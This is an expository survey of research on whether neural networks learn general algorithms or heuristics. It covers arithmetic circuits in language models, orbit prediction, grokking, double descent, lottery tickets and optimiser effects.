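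The steps must be easy to learn. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models learned addition and subtraction perfectly, but got only 8% of multiplications and divisions right after 100,000 steps of training, even though their training examples included written-out work. The division method required the models to estimate partial quotients. Results improved considerably when the researchers switched to dividing one digit at a time and taught the multiplication table before longer products.

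Step-by-step supervision also helps models that reason in internal states instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) finds that supervising each internal step makes training more stable than supervising the final answer alone.

All these fixes require someone who already knows the steps. Bai and colleagues had to know how to multiply before they could write the running sum into the loss, and they acknowledge that their auxiliary loss is specific to the task. Textbooks and forums contain many worked solutions, so pretraining on human text already includes some intermediate supervision.

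Whether training finds a solution can depend on the data as well as the model's size. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on multiplication examples, varying the share that included written steps. When all the examples included the steps, the models quickly learned to answer correctly by writing them out. When only a tenth did, models trained on seven-digit numbers failed to learn the written method in all three attempts, and later reinforcement learning did not correct this.

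Even a model that has learned the right steps may not have learned a general rule. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained a transformer to trace paths of six steps through a graph of 24 points. It soon did this perfectly, but it failed on paths of 12 steps in graphs of the same size. It succeeded on the longer paths only when they changed the set-up so that the model saw just the question and its latest step. The same change let a model trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle 50 or more.

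## When networks learn heuristics instead of general algorithms

A network can lower its loss without learning the rule that produced its data, because any collection of partial rules that gives the right answers on the training examples lowers the loss just as much. When such heuristics cover all the training data, the loss shows no sign that the network has missed the general rule, unlike in the multiplication experiments, where the stalled loss was a sign that something was missing.

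### Two rules that agree on the training data

Skalse gives a simple example in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, has to copy a string of bits. The training strings are all odd numbers in binary, so the last bit is always 1. Two rules fit these data perfectly:

- copy every bit;
- copy every bit except the last, and always write 1 there.

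A rule that copies every bit and a rule that copies all but the last bit, which it always sets to 1, both turn 101 into 101. Given 110, which is six, the first rule gives 110, but the second gives 111, which is seven.

In the simplest version of this task, gradient descent finds neither rule. Let the last output be w·x + b, where x is the last input bit and both w and b start at zero. Since x is always 1 in training, the loss is (1 − w − b)², which has the same slope in w as in b. So w and b rise together until each is 0.5 and the loss is zero. For an even number, x is 0, so the output is 0.5, halfway between the right answer (0) and the wrong one (1), and training on more odd numbers would not change this.

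A convolutional network that uses the same w and b at every position does learn to copy, because the other positions contain both zeros and ones, and only w = 1 and b = 0 fit them all. The two networks are trained on the same data and can both express the copying rule, so the difference comes from their inductive bias.

### Why training finds the easy rules first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. It leads to shortcut learning when the simple rule relies on something that is only correlated with the right answer in the training data. The transformer that counted the edges at each point to judge whether two points in a graph were connected had learned such a shortcut.

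Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss fastest. Suppose a network must answer yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common, and a shortcut gives the right answer 95% of the time. A network that gives each answer a 50% probability has an average loss of 1 bit per question. One that uses the shortcut, and puts 95% confidence in it, has an average loss of 0.29 bits. The shortcut removes 71% of the loss, so learning the general rule can lower it by at most another 0.29 bits. If the shortcut fits every training example, the general rule can't lower the loss any further than the shortcut can.

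A few partial rules can also cover much of a task together. Skalse describes a child who does well on arithmetic tests by memorising special cases, such as that anything times 0 is 0 and that anything times 1 stays the same. These two rules cover 36 of the 100 products from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9. Doubling a number to multiply it by 2 covers another 15, so the three rules cover 51% of the table. None of them applies to products of two-digit numbers.

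Whether a rule is simple depends on the learner. "Copy every bit" is a short instruction in a programming language, but a fully connected network has to learn it separately for each bit. Simplicity bias therefore helps a network find the general rule only if its architecture makes that rule simple. Skalse contrasts neural networks with inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a short logical program consistent with the examples. Such a system might learn how to transform a string from about five examples, but the search takes too much computation for large problems.

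### Shortcuts in multiplication

Language models that learn to multiply also start with the easy parts. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), Chunyuan Deng, Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion) to multiply numbers of three to five digits. With either 6,480 or 64,800 training examples, the models got over 95% of the first and last digits right, but accuracy in the middle of the answer fell to as little as 10%, which is no better than guessing. Bai and colleagues found much the same pattern in small transformers trained from scratch.

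To explain it, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues measured how well a few input digits predict one output digit. As in the four-digit products, the outer digits of the output depend on few input digits, while the middle ones depend on many. In 47 × 56 = 2,632, for example, the final 2 depends only on 7 × 6, but the 3 before it depends on all four input digits.

Models were most accurate on the output digits that could be predicted from the fewest input digits. Chunyuan Deng's team concluded that models first learn shortcuts that use the fewest digits, move on to ones that use more as training continues, and never learn the algorithm for multiplication.

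The evidence for the order of learning is stronger than the evidence for the claim about the algorithm. The researchers compared accuracy with the predicted strength of each shortcut, but did not look for the shortcuts inside the models. A network that was learning the general algorithm could learn the digits in the same order. Bai's model with the auxiliary loss also learned the outer digits first, and it went on to multiply almost perfectly.

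Another experiment changed the rules of arithmetic. Adding a constant to every sum, or multiplying every product by 2, 4 or 8, changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. Asking only for the last digit of the sum or product raised accuracy by 11 to 26 points. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues take this to mean that the models learn mappings between symbols, whether or not those mappings are true arithmetic, and that a mapping is harder to learn when the answers are more varied. But a model that computed the product could then double it, so the result does not rule out computation.

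### Inside the arithmetic of language models

Researchers can test for heuristics more directly by examining the units of a trained model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four general language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't train the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary training produces. Each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", contained two numbers and one of the four basic operations. They concentrated on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so has to produce the whole answer in one prediction.

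They located the relevant parts of the model by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's output with the stored one.
3. Measure whether the right answer, 158, becomes less likely and the other problem's answer, 38, becomes more likely. If so, the component matters.

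They did this for every attention head and every multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer.

To check that they had found the whole "circuit", the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They scored each version of the model by how strongly it favoured the correct answer, and calculated

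faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

The result was 0.96, so the circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's performance. The test included only problems that the model answers correctly, so 0.96 is not the model's accuracy at arithmetic.

About 200 neurons per MLP layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Most of these neurons responded to a pattern that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as whether the first number was even, and passed that information to later layers. An automated procedure sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these.

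Each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain numbers, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer, so no single neuron has to do the subtraction. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 numbers. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 gain from both. A third that raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165 would put 158 ahead. Nikankin's team calls this a "bag of heuristics".

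Switching neurons off confirmed that the heuristics cause the answers. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several relevant types at once reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of irrelevant ones. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

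On average, the problems that Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not explain the mistakes. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, and some of them failed to respond to problems that fit their pattern. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even may be active for most even numbers but not for 226.

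Nikankin and colleagues tested whether heuristics are a stage on the way to an algorithm by examining saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. Heuristics already explained most of the correct answers at step 23,000. The model gradually settled on its final set of heuristics, and no other mechanism replaced them by the end of training.

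The researchers acknowledge two limits of the study. They chose in advance which patterns to look for, so they may have imposed human categories on the models. The models also process multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which hides the individual digits that column addition relies on. A model that processes one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### Addition by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and found something closer to an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

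Inside each model, the representation of a number a closely fits a combination of nine quantities. One is a itself. The other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T works like a dial that makes one full turn every T numbers. The dial with T = 10 shows the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. Together with a, which increases steadily, the dials trace a helix.

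Turning each dial by the amount for the first number and then by the amount for the second adds the two numbers. For 27 + 58, the dial with T = 10 turns by 0.7 and then 0.8 of a full turn, one and a half turns in total, so it points to 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with T = 100 turns by 0.27 and then 0.58 of a full turn, so it points to 85. It would point to the same place for 185, but the linear part distinguishes the two. Researchers had already found this "Clock" algorithm in small transformers trained on modular addition.

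Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use these quantities. They gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, replaced its internal state for that number with the nine-part helical fit for the original number, and measured how far this restored the original answer. The fit had 86% of the effect of restoring the full internal state, compared with 37% for a polynomial of similar size. For multiplying by 1.5, the fit had only 66% of the effect, less than a general-purpose compression of the internal state, so the models must also represent numbers in other ways.

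In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for the activity of each important neuron in terms of the helix. When they replaced the real activity with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance. They suspect that the model combines two helices into one using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation.

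The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's activity rises and falls with the last digit of the sum, it can be described as part of the Clock or as a heuristic for detecting sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of a larger mixture, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

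Rules about ranges and last digits would form a general algorithm if they held for all numbers, so it matters how far they extend. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, the model gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and all three models become less accurate as the numbers get larger. Neither study tested its mechanism on numbers that span several tokens. The dials are more systematic than a table of memorised sums, but the evidence for them so far covers only a narrow range of numbers.

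### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The rules of arithmetic appear plainly in the training data, but in science the rule behind the data is usually hidden. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton derived those ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them.

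They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On unseen solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Then they trained the model further to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

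F = G·m1·m2 / r²

After training on the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that compared each case with its nearest neighbours by true mass, position and velocity produced the right law every time.

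A model trained on the board game Othello helps explain how good prediction can coexist with such failures. Its top choice was almost always a legal move, but when Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong position with the right set of legal moves. Telling apart two boards with the same legal moves doesn't help a model predict which moves are legal, so training does little to teach it the difference.

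Pretraining on Othello still helped a transformer learn a new task, even though what it had learned about the board was incomplete. The pretrained transformer identified which player had more tiles with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that learned this task from scratch.

Vafa's team also gave three 2025 reasoning models (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so this is weak evidence about what physics those models have learned.

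### What made the orbit model fail

In a published reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the original experiment presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each a separate token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu's team found that the trained model had recovered only a blurred map of space. Points on a circular orbit formed a scattered cloud, which makes it hard to work out distances and even harder to work out forces that depend on them.

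They measured what improves the map in a simpler task, predicting a point that moves back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V intervals, the error in the map was approximately

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Ten times as many intervals therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Using more numbers to represent each token inside the network helped only up to about eight. With 7,000 intervals, going from 32 numbers to 768 helped little or not at all, while reducing the intervals to 128 helped greatly.

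Liu's team then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, which taught it to recover from its small errors. The network now predicted orbits well, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly, while with two positions the reverse was true.

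Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

A network given only these two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, but it can calculate the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit the curve and extend it.

The result is evidence against the claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian quantities. It is also a problem for relying on scale, because the network that fitted ellipses had a lower prediction error than the one that encoded forces, so training for accuracy alone would select the ellipse-fitting network. Liu's team chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, but a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge.

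The reply leaves part of the original question open. In its simulations every sun had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network uses it to make predictions.

Nothing in Vafa's training data favored Newton's laws over Kepler's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and both sets of laws fit all the data. Two rules also fit all the training data for the network that copied odd numbers. Training a larger network on the same orbits would still provide no data that distinguished Newton's laws from Kepler's.

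### Good output from a poor internal structure

Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose a general form of this problem in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They challenge the belief that a network's internal representations improve as it gets larger and performs better. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce fractured representations, in which information about one thing is split into redundant pieces. These pieces also become entangled with unrelated ones, so behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

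The arithmetic circuits show some signs of fracture. Addition and subtraction are closely related, since 226 − 68 = 158 and 158 + 68 = 226 are two ways of writing the same fact. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. The remaining neurons overlap, so the model does share some of the work between operations.

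Ordinary tests can miss a fractured representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed but different predictions about what happens after an intervention. For example, a method that extends ellipses and one that calculates forces predict the same path for every undisturbed orbit. If a passing star pulls a planet off course, only the method that calculates forces can predict the new path.

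### Whether a large enough collection of heuristics is intelligence

Skalse distinguishes understanding from memorising by whether a system still gives reasonable answers to inputs unlike its training data. GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, which suggested to Skalse that it had memorised many chess positions without learning to search. But researchers could also edit a language model so that it consistently placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which Skalse took as evidence of understanding. Skalse considered the question still undecided.

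Skalse illustrates the sceptical view by comparing language models to a giant random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data, whose votes decide the output. A forest built from all of GPT-3's training text would probably write impressively and keep improving with more data. But Skalse thinks few people expect a big enough one to become generally intelligent.

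A critic in the comments found this plausible for the same reasons that apply to neural networks, but less likely, because nobody has shown random forests improving over such a wide range of scale. The critic also asked why a massive ensemble of simple heuristics could not be intelligent. Skalse accepted that it might be, on a loose definition of intelligence, but doubted that it would generalise far enough beyond its training data.

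The critic also argued that, by Skalse's standard, humans have only memorised heuristics for three-dimensional space, since they find their way easily in three dimensions but would struggle in ten. Skalse replied that a person could manage ten dimensions with effort, which shows more transfer than memorised heuristics would allow. Skalse added that nobody knows whether the brain learns in a way that resembles gradient descent, so a limit on gradient descent need not apply to the brain.

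Humans also rely on heuristics, so finding them in a network doesn't show that it can't be intelligent. But this comparison doesn't show that a particular network's heuristics generalize far enough. The word "heuristic" is also too broad to settle the question. Any computer program can be broken down into logic gates that each follow a simple local rule, so calling a network a bag of heuristics yields no predictions unless we also specify the inputs on which it should fail.

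The scaling hypothesis depends on how many rules a network needs as the task grows. A table of all sums of two-digit numbers (00 to 99) has 10,000 entries, and one for six-digit numbers has a trillion. Column addition needs only 200 entries for numbers of any length, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A bag of heuristics falls somewhere between these extremes. Scaling can eventually match column addition if the heuristics become more general as networks grow, but if larger networks mainly add narrow rules, each extension of the task will require many more of them.

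The arithmetic experiments offer little evidence on this point. Switching off relevant heuristic neurons made both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter Llama worse at arithmetic, so the larger model still relied on heuristics. The researchers did not measure whether its rules covered more cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models of different sizes may learn different algorithms for addition. If so, studying an 8-billion-parameter model may reveal little about the heuristics of a much larger one.

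## How size and longer training can lead to general rules

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that an algorithm was replacing Pythia's heuristics by the end of its training. Much smaller networks have switched from heuristics to an algorithm, and how they do it is the best technical argument that enough training can produce general rules.

### A long delay before the rule appears

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. The tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a limit like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. One table contained every division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so the network could learn about it only from how it combined with others. The researchers trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest.

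The network got nearly all its training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the entries right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Longer training could make up for missing data, but the time needed rose steeply as data was removed. On a table of permutations, with about 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing another 1% of the training data raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tables, the network did not generalise within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the entries.

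### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113, about 3,830 pairs. It memorised them quickly and generalised after roughly 10,000 passes over the data. Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for its method, now known as the Clock, in language models.

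The network places each number on a circle and adds angles. Take a modulus of 7, so that each number is one seventh of a turn (51.4°) from the next. To add 5 and 4, the network combines 257.1° and 205.7° into 462.9°. That is one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2, the right answer. The network stores only the sine and cosine of each angle, so it combines them with the identity for cos(x + y) that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J, and a similar one for the sine. It then scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum:

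| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 possible answers, a single circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong one, which scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with the numbers from 0 to 112 winding round them at frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while keeping only these five cut its loss by 70%.

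Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. From then until pass 9,400 it built the Clock, while the loss on both training and test data stayed flat. After that it discarded the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell. As in the parity experiments, the network had made steady progress while the curve was flat.

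*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar result for modular multiplication. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, so multiplying amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁸, which equals 3² = 2. Earlier researchers had found a dense mix of frequencies in networks trained on multiplication, which seemed to need a less intelligible method than addition. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few clean frequencies appeared. A researcher who finds only many narrow patterns in a network may therefore be missing a general rule because of how the analysis arranges the inputs, which is a reason for some caution about the "bag of heuristics" in language models.

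### The Pizza, a rival solution

Networks can also solve the task without the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on sums modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the Clock, but when they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, the network learned a different method.

The Clock has to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs, and attention can do this. Without it, the network averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 2 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 1 and 4, and both pairs add up to 5. So do 12 and 5, 11 and 6, 10 and 7, and 9 and 8, and their midpoints all lie on that line too. The network only has to tell which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. That takes an absolute value, which ReLU units compute easily.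 With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods score a candidate c as

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On the 12-hour dial it is 0.97 for 2 and 3, but only 0.26 for 12 and 5, and zero for 1 and 7. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is always the centre, so the circle can't be used to find their sum. The network makes up for this by using several circles, with different pairs opposite on each. With one circle it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%.

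The training data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the network's design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes other such differences. For example, one-layer perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A high test score isn't enough to tell which rule a network has found or where that rule is fragile.

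### Why the general rule can win

Why would a network that already gets every training example right change its method? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer with weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Training with it lowers

error on the training data + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the pull. Once all the answers are right, the network can still lower its error by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. The circuit that buys the most confidence for a given amount of weight gains at the expense of the others.

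Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general circuit needs 500 units of squared weight to reach some level of confidence, however many examples there are, and that memorising needs one unit per example. Memorising then needs less squared weight than the general circuit for 300 examples, but six times as much for 3,000. Grokking happens when the general circuit needs less squared weight but is slower to learn, so the network memorises first.

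Varma and colleagues then confirmed predictions from this account. A network that had grokked went back to memorising when they continued training it on a dataset smaller than the break-even size. With a dataset near that size, a network ended up with a mixture of both circuits and got 83% of the test examples right.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda's networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation (any pressure against complicated solutions), but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took a million steps. In their other runs, though, weight decay more than halved the data needed.

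This supports the scaling hypothesis where data is concerned, because more data should push networks towards general rules. Memorising a larger corpus takes more of a network's resources, while a general rule takes the same amount. The argument gives much less reason to expect general rules from adding parameters. It also compares the general rule with a lookup table, whereas a language model's alternative is a set of heuristics that each cover many cases. In Vafa's simulations, ellipses fitted every orbit, and adding more orbits would not have made them take more resources than Newton's laws.

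These rules are also general only in a limited sense, because the test questions are missing entries from the same table as the training examples. A network that has learned to add modulo 113 has no symbol for 113 and no way to add longer numbers.

### Grokking in ordinary pretraining

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is an edge case with little bearing on practical models. It appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, their networks' training and test losses fell together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required greatly inflated starting weights.

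A network that shows no delay may still have learned a general rule, because it may have learned the rule before memorising much. The important question for language models is whether they keep replacing narrow solutions with broader ones, and there is some evidence on this from a real pretraining run.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. After lightly training the model to follow instructions, they measured generalisation by its scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They paired groups of training texts with similar test questions. In the mathematics groups they show, test scores rose only after the loss on the paired texts had levelled off, and the delay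 was longer for harder material.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks. Li and colleagues used this to follow each text's route through the model. After the model had memorised the texts, their routes kept becoming more alike. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was finding structure that the texts share.

The changing routes are more convincing than the jumps in test performance, because Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Each group was therefore bound to show a jump at about that point. "Memorised" is also a strange word to use when the model sees most texts only once, since the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it. The result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that abilities follow the loss, because the loss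 on selected texts can be flat while the loss on the whole corpus is still falling.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing language models of different designs trained on the same text. All of them represented numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10, three of the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark used in their fit. But in the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, a simple readout could not recover a number's remainder from this representation much better than chance. Training on ordinary text is evidently enough to produce the periodic pattern that the Clock relies on, but the pattern alone doesn't mean that a network can use it.

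### Errors that rise and then fall with size

Double descent is more directly about size. According to classical statistics, a model that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits the noise, so test error should fall and then rise as the model grows. In many experiments, however, the error peaks where the model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with image networks trained on CIFAR-10 after researchers made 15% of the training labels wrong.

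Suppose, for example, that the true rule is y = x, and the only training point has x = 0.1 and, because of noise, y = 0.6. A model with a single weight can fit this point only by setting the weight to 6. For a new input of x = 1, it then predicts 6 instead of 1.

If the model has a second, irrelevant input that happens to equal 1 in the training example, many pairs of weights fit exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest, about 0.06 and 0.59. For a new example with x = 1 and an irrelevant input between −1 and 1, the prediction lies between −0.53 and 0.65. That is still wrong, but far less so. The larger model does better because training can find an exact fit with small weights, whereas at the peak there is only one exact fit. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes an odd consequence of this, which is that training a model of fixed size on more data can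 make it worse, by bringing it closer to the point where it can only just fit the data exactly.

Double descent has two weaknesses as evidence for scale. First, it isn't special to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that it also occurs in linear models and random forests, and traces it back three decades before its rediscovery in 2019. Second, a falling error past the peak need not mean that the model has found an algorithm, since even Skalse's giant random forest could benefit from a second descent.

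The other weakness is that language models aren't on that part of the curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that double descent generally doesn't appear in the scaling studies by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, and suggest that ordinary regularisation explains its absence. Language models are also trained on too much text to fit it exactly, and getting past the peak would take far more parameters or far less text.

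### Lottery tickets

A larger network may also help by giving training more places to start. Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork which could reach the same accuracy if trained alone, in no more steps. They looked for these "winning tickets" as follows:

1. Train the full network.
2. Remove the connections that standard pruning methods judge unimportant, usually those with the smallest weights.
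3. Reset the remaining weights to their values from before training.
4. Train the small network that is left.

The small networks matched the original's accuracy, and some learned faster and did better on new data. A ticket wins because of the combination of its connections and its starting weights.

The number of candidates grows very quickly with size. A layer of 20 units contains 184,756 groups of ten, while a layer of 40 units contains about 848 million. On this view, a network must be large to find a solution that a small one could represent. This fits the teacher and student experiments, in which one or two spare units removed most of the poor local optima.

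Later work has supported less of the lottery ticket hypothesis than its popularity suggests. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) summarises a follow-up which found that subnetworks reach full accuracy only if the randomness of the training batches doesn't change where they end up. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that winning tickets exist, but say that the procedure for finding them is very sensitive to training settings and that nobody has a practical way to find one without training the full network first. Frankle has since said that people should no longer research lottery tickets. The observation that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a network's performance has survived, and it helped researchers compress trained models.

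Making a network wider also helps only if one of its randomly initialized subnetworks starts with a useful signal that gradient descent can amplify, which is why extra width soon stopped helping on the parity task.

### Large steps and flat minima

Along with size and training time, the step size, or learning rate, affects where a network ends up, because a network trained with large steps can't settle in a sharply curved minimum. If the curvature is h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by (1 − step size × h). With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves each time. With a curvature of 30, it doubles and changes sign, so the network overshoots further with every step.

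The two-weight network from the discussion of saddle points, with the loss (1 − w1·w2)², shows what can happen next. Start it at w1 = 4 and w2 = 0.3, close to a minimum where the curvature is 32, and use a step size of 0.1:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 17 | 33 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The loss grows about 800-fold and then collapses. The weights end near 0.75 and 1.33, at a minimum with a curvature of about 5. A step size of 0.01 would have left the network in the sharp minimum where it started. Researchers discovered this "catapult" in wide networks in 2020, according to Meltzer and Liu (2023), who prove in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* that it occurs in a large class of simple models.

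Many researchers think that flat minima generalise better. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the solution doesn't depend on precise weights and is in that sense simpler. Power and colleagues found that adding noise to training helped their networks to generalise, and suggested that the noise might lead them to flatter minima.

The same two-weight example shows why others doubt it. Its sharp and flat minima give the same function, because the output depends only on the product of the weights, which is 1 in both. Similarly, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's doesn't change the output of a ReLU network without bias terms, so rescaling can make a minimum sharper without changing any prediction. Curvature alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises. At most, flatness correlates with something else that does, perhaps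 only among the solutions that training tends to find.

### Whether the optimiser changes the solution

Like the step size, the choice of optimiser might change where training ends. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that it does, and that researchers should choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it favours as well as for its speed.

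Small experiments support them. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent ended in flatter, more compact regions than L-BFGS, which uses estimates of curvature and could reach a much lower loss. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), networks trained on financial data with different optimisers had indistinguishable test errors but learned different functions.

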